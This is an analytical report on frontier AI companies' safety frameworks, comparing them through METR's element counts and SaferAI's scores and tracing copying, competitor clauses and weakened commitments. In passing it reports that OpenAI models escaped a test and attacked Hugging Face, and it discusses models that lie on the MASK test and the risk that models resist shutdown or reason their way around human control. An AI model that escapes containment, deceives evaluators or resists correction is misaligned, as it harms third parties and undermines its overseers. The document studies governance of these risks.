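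Competition explains some of the scores. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which also advertises the models. Competition explains less about the scores on rewards for finding flaws. Companies have a commercial reason to publicise these schemes, yet half the companies scored zero.

The study has no scores from before 2023, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. There is even less evidence about safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), few outsiders have assessed whether developers comply with them, partly because no standard external audit exists.

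### When frameworks gave way

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report a model's safety tests, and published one the following month. When Grok 4 came out, xAI's safety framework was still a draft consisting largely of placeholders, so the company broke with industry custom more clearly than with any definite rule of its own.

A clearer case followed within weeks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes it among several that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has documented. In August 2025 xAI adopted a full framework, which ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Its later Grok 4.1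 Thinking lied 49% of the time. The limit may have begun to constrain xAI by then, or xAI may have aimed for a score that only just passed.

OpenAI also relied on a narrow reading of its safety framework. In February 2026 it rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, a level that appeared to require safeguards against the model acting on its own aims. The company said that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it has no robust way to measure. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

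In both disputes, the company kept its rule and argued that the model fell outside it. Precise wording would have helped with OpenAI's framework, but xAI's limit was already a number. A company can avoid even an exact threshold if it decides what its own rule covers.

Strict rules can also distort the tests that are supposed to trigger them. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Fear of losing ground to rivals is part of that pressure, and Anthropic later gave it as a reason for weakening its promises.

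Gallagher concludes that self-written rules will converge on the weakest ones, but the cases don't support a claim that strong. They come from a watchdog, which looks for violations, so they can show that frameworks sometimes fail but not how often.

### When a framework held a model back

Some written commitments have changed what companies did. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are one example, and OpenAI made a larger sacrifice over a model called Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

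Eleven days later, the company disclosed a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped training its latest models intended for release with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It restarted the large run on 28 August. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. By then it considered the safeguards good enough to release the model with restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

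It is hard to tell how much of this the framework caused. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI linked the two-week pause to that incident. But it also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A company might well stop training after such an embarrassment even without a framework. The restrictions of 7 August are better evidence that the policy mattered, because OpenAI imposed them after its own tests of a model that was not involved in the attack.

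*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) quotes sceptical online commentators, who objected that outsiders could not verify the new protections and that a lab could use a safety pause to disguise a training run that was going badly. Investors were disappointed with OpenAI's revenue growth at the time, which gave the company a reason to want a good excuse but also made a real delay more costly.

OpenAI said that its new approach "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and that it would revise the document to match. If this account is accurate, OpenAI's practice already went further than its written policy, and someone who scored only the published framework that August would have missed the improvement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as ABC News reported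 in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

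## How far AI safety frameworks have converged

Outsiders can compare AI developers' written safety frameworks but can rarely see what the developers do. METR and SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) examined the same twelve frameworks. METR recorded which topics each framework covers, while SaferAI scored how strong and specific its commitments are. The frameworks look much more alike on METR's measure than on SaferAI's.

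### The same headings

In its December 2025 comparison, METR looked for nine elements in each framework.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Revision clause | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
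| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Full capability elicitation means testing for the most a model can do, which can include first training it not to refuse harmful requests. Magic and xAI have thresholds but, according to METR, have not committed to full elicitation.

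The twelve frameworks contain 89 of a possible 108 elements (nine for each framework), or 82%. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine, while Cohere's has only four.

METR's choice of elements makes the frameworks look somewhat more alike than they are. METR drew its list from the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies, so those three automatically contain every element. The nine later frameworks together contain 62 of a possible 81 elements, or 77%. The list would also miss any provision that the later frameworks share but the first three lack.

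The frameworks agree most about the best-known threats. In METR's table of the threats they cover, eleven (all but Cohere's) include biological or chemical weapons, and ten include cyberattacks. Six cover the automation of AI research, five cover some form of autonomous operation or loss of human control, and only Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's cover manipulation.

Most companies don't explain why they left a threat out of their frameworks. Cohere is an exception, at least for nuclear and radiological weapons and for models that replicate themselves. It argues that the methods for studying whether models will develop such abilities and cause real harm are still immature.

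A framework can also name a threat without setting a threshold for it. The Anthropic policy that METR examined listed cyberattacks as a danger to investigate and left the threshold and safeguards for a later version. xAI's policy relied on its models' ordinary refusals to prevent cyber misuse, because the models had proved less capable than a human professional in outside tests.

### Unequal commitments

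Stelling and colleagues divided their 65 criteria into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. One criterion is whether the company has stated the maximum risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

Each criterion has a seven-step scale. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% only for an exemplary one. Firm promises earn more than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, one covering governance and the other everything else, and two more checked the results for consistency. SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so companies can dispute specific judgements.

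The overall scores run from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 20% or below. The table shows these scores alongside the number of METR's elements in each framework.

| Developer | METR's elements (of 9) | SaferAI's overall score | SaferAI's governance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 38% |
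| Meta | 9 | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 7% |

The six frameworks with all nine elements score higher on average (25%) than the other six (13%). But scores among the complete frameworks range from 18% to 34%, so a company can include every element and still promise about half as much as the top scorer.

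All twelve frameworks have provisions on accountability, but their governance scores range from 7% to 49%, the widest spread of the four parts. Only Anthropic describes in detail a senior officer responsible for risk, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. SaferAI chose criteria that industries such as nuclear power and aviation took decades to meet, and even a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score only 54%. A score of 18% does not mean that a company controls 18% of its risk. Comparing companies is more informative. The strongest framework scored about four times as high as the weakest, which is evidence that developers had not all settled at the same minimum by late 2025.

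### One clause in three versions

METR credits G42, Meta and Nvidia with conditions for halting development, but the three clauses would have very different effects.

G42's framework matches levels of dangerous ability to levels of protection for the model's weights. If G42 cannot reach the required level of protection, "further capabilities development of the model must be paused".

Meta's clause requires it to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios in its framework and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Before abandoning the model, Meta also checks whether some other obstacle would prevent the catastrophe. If so, it adds the new scenarios to its framework and assesses the model again.

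Nvidia's clause, as METR quotes it, combines early detection of risks with "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". The sentence does not define when a pause is necessary.

Suppose G42, Meta and Nvidia are each training a model that could guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. None of them can yet protect the weights well enough, and a rival already sells a model with the same ability. G42 would have to pause training. Meta could argue that its model does not uniquely enable anything and continue training, although a lower threshold in its framework would probably still prevent release. Nvidia could justify either pausing or continuing. METR's count includes all three companies under the same commitment, despite these differences.

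Tests can vary in the same way. G42 promises full elicitation, but it may presume that a model is below a threshold if the model does worse on public benchmarks than an outside model known to be safe. Whether G42 runs in-depth tests therefore depends partly on how well another organisation tested its own model.

### What the scores cannot show

SaferAI's scores share a weakness with METR's counts, though it is milder. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process would work. A company could earn a good score for defining its thresholds precisely even if it set them so high that a dangerous model would pass. It could also score well for promising an outside audit, then hire an auditor with little expertise.

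They also scored only the frameworks, so a careless company with a detailed document could outscore a careful one with a brief document. This choice affects the ranking. Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind, whose framework uses more discretionary language. The Future of Life Institute and the website AI Lab Watch, which also consider evidence such as research and model cards, put Google DeepMind ahead.

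G42's third place needs particular care because SaferAI helped write its framework. The result depends heavily on G42's governance score. Without it, G42 averages just under 20% on the other three parts and falls to fifth, behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. People who know how other industries govern risk would probably write a good governance section, so this doesn't show that the scoring was biased. But SaferAI helped choose both what went into G42's framework and what counted as good, so a score from someone else would be more convincing.

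The scores also come from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether frameworks have converged. The spread was 26 points in 2025, but it could have been 15 or 50 before. SaferAI also rated companies in 2024, but it then counted all their public documents, so those ratings cannot serve as a baseline.

Some of the scores are already out of date. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that seven of the twelve developers had published at least two labelled versions of their frameworks, and that most changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. Zhu tracked individual commitments and did not score whole frameworks, so the study cannot show whether the gap between the strongest and weakest frameworks has narrowed.

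### Whether the template caused the likeness

Some of the resemblances are too specific to be coincidences. As METR quotes them, Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", and Magic's has one for "a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling". Both companies might worry about automated AI research, but they are unlikely to have chosen almost the same words independently. OpenAI and Microsoft both use the phrase "highly dangerous novel threat" in their top threshold for biology.

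Other passages have the same form but different numbers. Anthropic promised to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Naver aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Microsoft repeats its first round of tests at least every six months. A company may well have taken the idea of a fixed trigger for retesting from another's framework and chosen its own number.

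Such matches suggest that the drafters had seen each other's texts, but they don't show who copied whom. Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised their policies, so either could have picked up a phrase from a later adopter. Two companies that share a phrase could also both have taken it from someone else.

Four other causes could explain much of the broader likeness.

Any group of experts who listed the worst uses of AI would probably include biological weapons and cyberattacks. This could explain why nearly all the frameworks cover these threats, but not why the frameworks share unusual phrases.

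**Shared advisers.** METR publishes example frameworks and offers to help developers write their own. One of these examples, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, describes itself as "a basic template" for companies whose models are not yet among the most capable. It starts with cheap preliminary tests and has separate measures for models at the frontier. Magic's policy has a similar structure. If one of its models scores above 50% on a coding benchmark, Magic must add a full set of tests for dangerous abilities before developing its models much further.

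The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also gives advice. Its *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* recommends that companies describe the safeguards they plan to apply at each threshold. The frameworks of the Forum's four founders and two later members, Amazon and Meta, contain a combined 53 of a possible 54 elements on METR's list. Those of the other six companies contain 36 of 54, including nine from G42, which had SaferAI's help. One would expect this pattern if advisers spread the format. But the Forum's members are also large companies with more staff to write a policy, and three of them wrote the frameworks from which METR made its list.

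All twelve companies signed the Seoul commitments, agreeing to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay below them. Governments wrote the commitments after Anthropic and OpenAI had published their policies. If the drafters borrowed from those policies, the commitments were one of the ways the template spread rather than a separate cause of convergence.

The twelve companies had all published their first frameworks by March 2025, before the European Union finished its code of practice that July and California passed its law in September. The final texts therefore cannot have influenced those first versions. However, the European code went through several public drafts, which might have influenced some of them. METR based an early version of its sample framework on the third draft.

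Laws are a more plausible cause of later revisions. The final European code requires every signatory to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In METR's table, only Google DeepMind's framework covers all four, and the company added manipulation and misalignment in updates.

Companies also influenced lawmakers. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared measures in the draft code with commitments companies had already made. Where a company's commitment came first, the code cannot have caused it, and the drafters may have copied the company.

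Researchers could separate these causes by looking at wording and dates together, since each cause should leave different traces.

| Cause | What the wording would show | What the dates would show |
|---|---|---|
| Copying an early framework | The same unusual phrases, numbers and omissions | The closest match is to the version available when the copier was writing |
| Common threats | The same dangers in different words | Likeness even where neither company could have seen the other's text |
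| A shared adviser | The closest matches are among the adviser's clients | Likeness begins after the adviser starts work |
| The Seoul commitments | Likeness mainly on the topics in that text | A jump after May 2024 |
| New laws | Terms from the law or a draft of it | A jump after a draft or final text appears |

Shared omissions are useful evidence of copying because companies have little reason to leave out the same thing independently. For instance, none of the twelve frameworks commits to a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed, though this could also be because the task is hard. A better test would be to look for wording that a company later abandoned. Anthropic replaced its 2023 policy in October 2024, so a framework from early 2025 that repeated a distinctive phrase found only in the 2023 version would be strong evidence of copying.

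Most of the later frameworks appeared in early 2025, when the Seoul commitments were coming due, METR and the Forum were giving advice, and the European code was being drafted. If the frameworks suddenly became more similar at that time, almost every explanation would fit, so the dates alone would reveal little about the cause.

Two studies from 2026 provide some of the tools for such a test, but neither runs it. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) built a system that compares two policy documents on a fixed list of safety activities and scores their similarity on each. They ran it on ten public documents with five language models, and the results varied substantially with the choice of model. Three human experts who scored two pairs of documents agreed closely with one another, but the models' scores differed from theirs. Even an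 accurate similarity score would not show which document influenced the other.

Zhu collected all but three of the known public versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and compared each version with the same company's previous one. Comparing versions across companies would come much closer to testing for copying, and Zhu has released the collection for others to use. The matching phrases make some copying very likely, but nobody has measured how much of the frameworks' overall similarity it explains.

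### Developers that publish nothing

The figures so far cover only companies that published a framework. Six other companies signed the Seoul commitments but had not published one by the end of 2025. If they are counted as having none of METR's nine elements, the share of elements present falls from 82% to 55%.

Chinese developers account for much of the gap. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Of the three, only Z.ai had promised one in Seoul.

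These companies had a template to copy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released in July 2025 as an example for developers to adopt. The framework has "yellow lines" that give early warning of a danger and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, with thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had also signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024, promising to assess their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards.

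Chinese official guidance covers many of the same severe dangers as Western frameworks, including weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Awareness of these dangers and a ready-made template were therefore not enough to make these Chinese companies publish a framework by June 2026. One possible reason is that they already answer to a regulator. China requires providers of many public AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, although the rules mainly concern content and conventional security. Companies that have met these requirements may see little benefit in publishing further commitments.

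A developer without a framework may still test its models. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities without publishing the results.

Zhang and colleagues argue that other jurisdictions are "independently reaching similar conclusions" to China's about catastrophic risks and how to manage them, which would mean that similar policies could arise without copying. But their own account gives reasons to doubt this independence. A November 2025 report from a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government refers to risk frameworks from the European Union, the United Kingdom and major AI developers. The Shanghai framework recommends LAB-Bench, a biology test that Anthropic has used on its own models. Chinese drafters had evidently seen Western work, so a resemblance between their policies and Western ones is weak evidence that common threats alone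 lead to the same text.

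## Whether commitments beyond the shared template get copied

Some frameworks contain promises that are stronger than those in the shared template or missing from it. If other developers copy these promises, standards can keep rising after everyone has adopted the template. Otherwise, the improvements remain limited to the companies that introduced them.

### The best provision on every criterion

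Stelling and colleagues measured how much developers could gain by copying one another. They calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve companies has on each of the 65 criteria. This is the average of the highest scores on each criterion, weighted in the same way as the companies' own scores.

Suppose there were only two companies and three criteria, with outside audits counting for half of the total:

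| | Outside audit (50%) | Anonymous reporting (25%) | Stated limit on risk (25%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Company B | 10% | 90% | 10% | 30% |
| Peer ceiling | 90% | 90% | 10% | 70% |

Company A could reach 70% by copying B's reporting channel, and B could reach it by copying A's audit. Neither has properly stated how much risk it accepts, so neither can improve on that criterion by copying the other. To score above 70%, one of them would have to write something new.

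The actual ceiling is 54%, three times the median score of 18%. Even Anthropic, in first place with 34%, could gain 20 points by copying. The gap varies a lot between the four parts of the assessment:

| Part | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling | Gap between median and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% | 55 points |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% | 33 points |
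| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% | 31 points |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% | 22 points |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the governance gap may reflect a failure to adopt existing practices. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and an AI developer could set up either without any advance in AI research. Yet G42 scored 90% for having a management risk committee, and no other company scored above 25%. In risk analysis, by contrast, developers may lack methods to adopt. None has shown, for instance, that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated limit.

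The scores for safeguards fit this explanation. The ceiling is 74% for protecting a model's weights, where companies can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity, and 40% for safeguards against misuse by customers, where they have less to borrow.

But a lack of methods doesn't explain every low score in risk analysis. A company doesn't need new methods to ask outsiders how much risk is acceptable, yet almost none of the twelve frameworks mentions doing so. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Other companies could set a threshold too, although they would still struggle to measure whether their models stayed within it.

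The ceiling is probably somewhat too high because it uses the top score on each criterion, including any that the researchers accidentally set too high. Some provisions may also be hard for other developers to copy. Amazon got the highest score for security partly by describing encryption services from its own cloud business, and most developers don't have one.

A large gap also does not show that developers refuse to copy, because most of the twelve had published their first framework less than a year before the assessment and had little time to learn from one another.

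### Good provisions from outside the leading five

Stelling and colleagues treat Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the five leading developers. One of the other seven companies has the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. If the top scores were spread evenly among all twelve companies, those seven would have about 38. The leaders therefore have more than their share, but the other companies have not merely copied them.

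G42 promises a yearly external audit of whether it is following its framework. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic also promised an outside review about once a year, but the review would cover only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. Nvidia promises regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. Cohere, which has the lowest overall score, has the clearest process for ranking risks by likelihood and severity.

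These provisions may be real innovations that the leaders could learn from, but they may also be promises that were easy to make. A company whose models are far from dangerous can commit to almost anything that applies only to dangerous models, because it doesn't expect to have to keep the commitment soon.

One way to identify real innovation is to ask when a promise starts to cost money. G42 has some of the most detailed requirements for protecting model weights, but the strictest apply only once a model reaches a high level of capability. G42's annual audit and Nvidia's drills cost money every year, whatever the companies' models can do, so they are better candidates than the strictest weight protections.

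This test works only if the companies keep their promises, which SaferAI's scores don't measure because they cover only the text of the policies. An audit is also less threatening to a company with few dangerous models, since the auditor has less to find. Whatever G42's motives, not every developer had followed its example by July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute was still urging Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to create some way of auditing its framework.

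### Four provisions and where they went

A developer can copy a new provision into its framework only when it revises the framework. By September 2026, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia had each published only one labelled version, according to Zhu. The latest versions from the other seven developers were Anthropic's 3.4, Google DeepMind's 3.1, Meta's 2, Naver's 2.0, OpenAI's 2 (April 2025), Microsoft's from February 2026 and xAI's from June 2026.

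The table follows four provisions through these revisions and related documents.

| Provision | Early example | Later examples | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reporting of non-compliance | Anthropic, October 2024 | G42 and Microsoft, early 2025 | Partial spread |
| Thresholds for harmful manipulation | OpenAI, December 2023 (dropped in April 2025) | Google DeepMind, September 2025; Anthropic, March 2026 | Spreading again |
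| Thresholds for misalignment | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | xAI, August 2025, in a different form | The topic spread, but few thresholds did |
| Regular public Risk Reports | Anthropic, February 2026 | No clear example | Stalled |

Anthropic lets staff anonymously report possible violations of its safety policy to the executive in charge of it. It also promises to protect them from retaliation and to let them go to the board if the complaint concerns that executive. G42 offers a similar channel. Microsoft also allows anonymous reports, but through "existing" channels that cover the whole company, so it probably didn't take the idea from Anthropic. xAI promised in August 2025 to protect whistleblowers, including those who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Most of the other eight companies scored 10% or less on this criterion.

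California has required large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel since January 2026, so a company that adds one now may just be obeying the law. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. No other developer had made that promise when Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Staff at companies that copy the channel may therefore still have reasons to stay silent.

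Harmful manipulation has a less direct history. OpenAI set risk levels for persuasion in its first framework but removed them when it revised the document. Three months later, the European Union's code of practice made harmful manipulation one of the risks its signatories must consider, and Google DeepMind introduced a threshold for it that September.

The change log in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is the clearest evidence of what prompted the later changes. It lists harmful manipulation and loss of control among the additions Microsoft made after the European code and the California and New York laws were final. According to Zhu, Anthropic added tiers for manipulation, which it called "nascent", to its separate compliance framework on 2 March 2026. A company that mainly wanted to match Google DeepMind could have put them in its voluntary policy. Both companies seem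 to have made these additions because of the law, although they may have taken some of the wording from a rival's text.

The law has been more effective at getting developers to name a risk than at getting them to set a threshold for it. Microsoft's framework lists harmful manipulation as a capability the company tracks, but in place of thresholds it has a statement that the company is still researching how to test for it. The entry for loss of control is almost identical. Neither entry specifies what test result should stop a release.

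The same problem is clearer with misalignment. Google DeepMind set levels for "instrumental reasoning", roughly a model's ability to work out how to get around human control. But the September 2025 version of its policy described the misalignment thresholds as exploratory and for illustration only, and set no limit on acceptable risk for them. xAI instead set a limit on how often a model may lie in a test. These measures are quite different, so xAI doesn't seem to have copied Google DeepMind.

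Other developers have taken up the subject but have not agreed on a measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that several developers added sections on misalignment, manipulation or autonomous replication during 2025. Meta's 2026 revision and DeepSeek's new policy both cover loss of control. Meta's revision added 57 commitments in all, a third of the additions that Zhu found across the frameworks. Developers still have no mature threshold for misalignment to copy, which looks like the shortage of methods that SaferAI suspected in risk analysis.

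Anthropic has already shown that a company can write Risk Reports. It published a forerunner, a report on its safeguards, in May 2025 and committed to regular reports in February 2026. It promises a report every three to six months that explains how its models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and its safeguards fit together, and that estimates the overall risk. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report with little or nothing redacted, including Anthropic's reasoning and decisions. When Anthropic announced this, it said its current models did not yet require such a review, though it was running trials.

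No rival has clearly adopted the same practice. Microsoft, which revised its framework in the same month, promises to publish information about individual models but not a regular report on the company's overall risk. The Future of Life Institute credited none of Anthropic's competitors with a comparable report in its July list of each company's progress. That is weak evidence because the list covers only highlights. A few months is also not long for a large company to copy a new practice.

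Rivals may not want to publish similar reports because a company that publishes less avoids embarrassing criticism. In its reports, Anthropic has to describe any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the whole industry. In a review published in November 2026, METR said that Anthropic's August report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could make that criticism because Anthropic had published something specific enough to dispute.

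The effort required can't fully explain why developers don't copy such provisions. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every change for five revisions of its policy, and Zhu found that no other developer does this. A marked-up copy takes almost no effort to make, but it shows readers exactly which promises a company has weakened. xAI published no account of what changed in any of its four revisions.

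There is little direct evidence that graders caused any of the copying. The Future of Life Institute urged DeepSeek to publish a framework in July 2026, and DeepSeek published one in December. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the institute's index after expanding its framework. Either company may have wanted a better grade. But the institute noted that several developers, including Meta, were updating their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, and those deadlines are a stronger reason to act than a grade.

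Rivals may influence a developer's safeguards more than its policy text. Anthropic reports that some companies have installed filters similar to its own to block help with biological weapons. Those companies may have done so because their own tests showed a need. Still, developers have more reason to copy a working filter, which can protect them from a scandal, than to add a page to a framework, which mostly gives critics more to check.

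### A code for the model instead of the company

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models. It departs from the usual safety framework, which sets out what a company should do when a model becomes dangerous, by setting out how the model should behave. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reported that the code runs to 37 pages and will guide the models Microsoft develops from 2027.

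Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and must communicate in ways people can understand. It must also count any breach of the code as a failure, so that it has no reason to break the rules to finish a task. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), Microsoft consulted experts, then invited public comments for six weeks, and planned to use the code in training after that. The company left some questions open, such as how a model should treat a user in a sensitive state.

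Microsoft used a kind of document that Anthropic had made familiar, but filled it with its own views. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described the company's code as something like a constitution, and Anthropic had published a constitution for its Claude models years earlier. The two documents differ sharply on at least one point. Anthropic's expresses deep uncertainty about whether Claude could be sentient or have moral status, while Microsoft's declares that its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights.

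Suleyman cited the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as a reason for urgency. But the attack can't have prompted the project, because by September Microsoft had been working on the code for five or six months. It may have affected the final draft or the timing of publication.

METR's list of common elements and SaferAI's scores cover only safety frameworks, so neither would reflect a code like this. The code forbids a model to resist being shut down, but a developer also needs to decide what it will do if testing shows that a model might resist anyway. A framework would normally cover this, but the code does not. Microsoft's February framework includes a general promise to pause if the company cannot sufficiently reduce a risk, but it has no threshold for loss of control to determine when to do so.

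## Whether revised frameworks follow rivals downward

When developers revise their frameworks, they can weaken old promises as well as add new ones. Zhu found that most changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, and the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index called such changes "moving the goalposts". Pessimists about templates expect more developers to do this, because a developer that sees a rival relax a safeguard has a reason to relax its own.

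Developers sometimes weaken promises for reasons unrelated to rivals. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the time between full rounds of safety tests from three months to six. Anthropic explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of improving their methods. Anthropic also admitted at the time that it had finished its latest round three days late. A researcher looking for a downward pull needs changes that developers themselves connect to their competitors.

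### Clauses that mention rivals

A competitor clause lets a developer change its safeguards, or judge a model's risk, based on what rivals have done. Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, had a narrow one. According to Williams and Freund, it let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic made the clause much broader a year later, and by April 2025 three other leading developers had their own.

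| Framework | What a rival has to do | What the developer may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Scale up so recklessly that catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass one of Anthropic's thresholds, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards, while pressing the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protocols | Hold back from adopting its own |
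| Meta, February 2025 | Offer a model with the same dangerous ability | Argue that its own model does not "uniquely" enable the harm |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards, but keep them stronger than the rival's |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. Before lowering a safeguard, the company has to confirm what the rival did and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to announce the change. If every developer had this clause and followed it, none could be the first to lower its safeguards, because each would have to wait for another to release a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. But a single developer that lacked the clause or ignored it could still lead all the others to lower theirs.

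Meta's test is looser because its threshold moves whenever a competitor releases a more capable model, without anyone deciding to lower a standard. DeepSeek's risk tiers move the same way.

Some of the 2025 revisions, however, strengthened companies' commitments on particular points, whether or not the companies kept them. In August, xAI replaced its placeholder draft with a framework that had numerical limits. Google DeepMind's version 3, which introduced its manipulation threshold that September, also extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

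### How small increases add up

Suppose developers allow each new model to be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market. No developer has published such a rule, but it is a simple version of judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. If the riskiest model has a risk of 10, the next may have a risk of 11. That model then becomes the standard of comparison, so the one after it may reach 12.1, and the *n*th new model may reach 10 × 1.1ⁿ.

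| Release | Permitted risk, no cap | Permitted risk, cap of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 12.1 | Stopped |
| 3 | 13.3 | |
| 4 | 14.6 | |
| 5 | 16.1 | |

Suppose the riskiest public model has a risk score of 10, and each new release is 10% riskier than the last. Five releases raise the risk by 61%, and eight more than double it, yet every developer could truthfully report that its own model was only slightly riskier than one the public could already use. An absolute cap of 12 would block the second release, because the cap doesn't rise when a rival releases a riskier model. The developer would have to make the model safer before selling it. Measuring the 10% from the riskiest model available on a fixed date would also limit the risk, since no release could then exceed 11.

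A cap requires someone to measure total risk, which is harder than comparing two models. Anthropic found its own fixed thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that it was high. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies ended.

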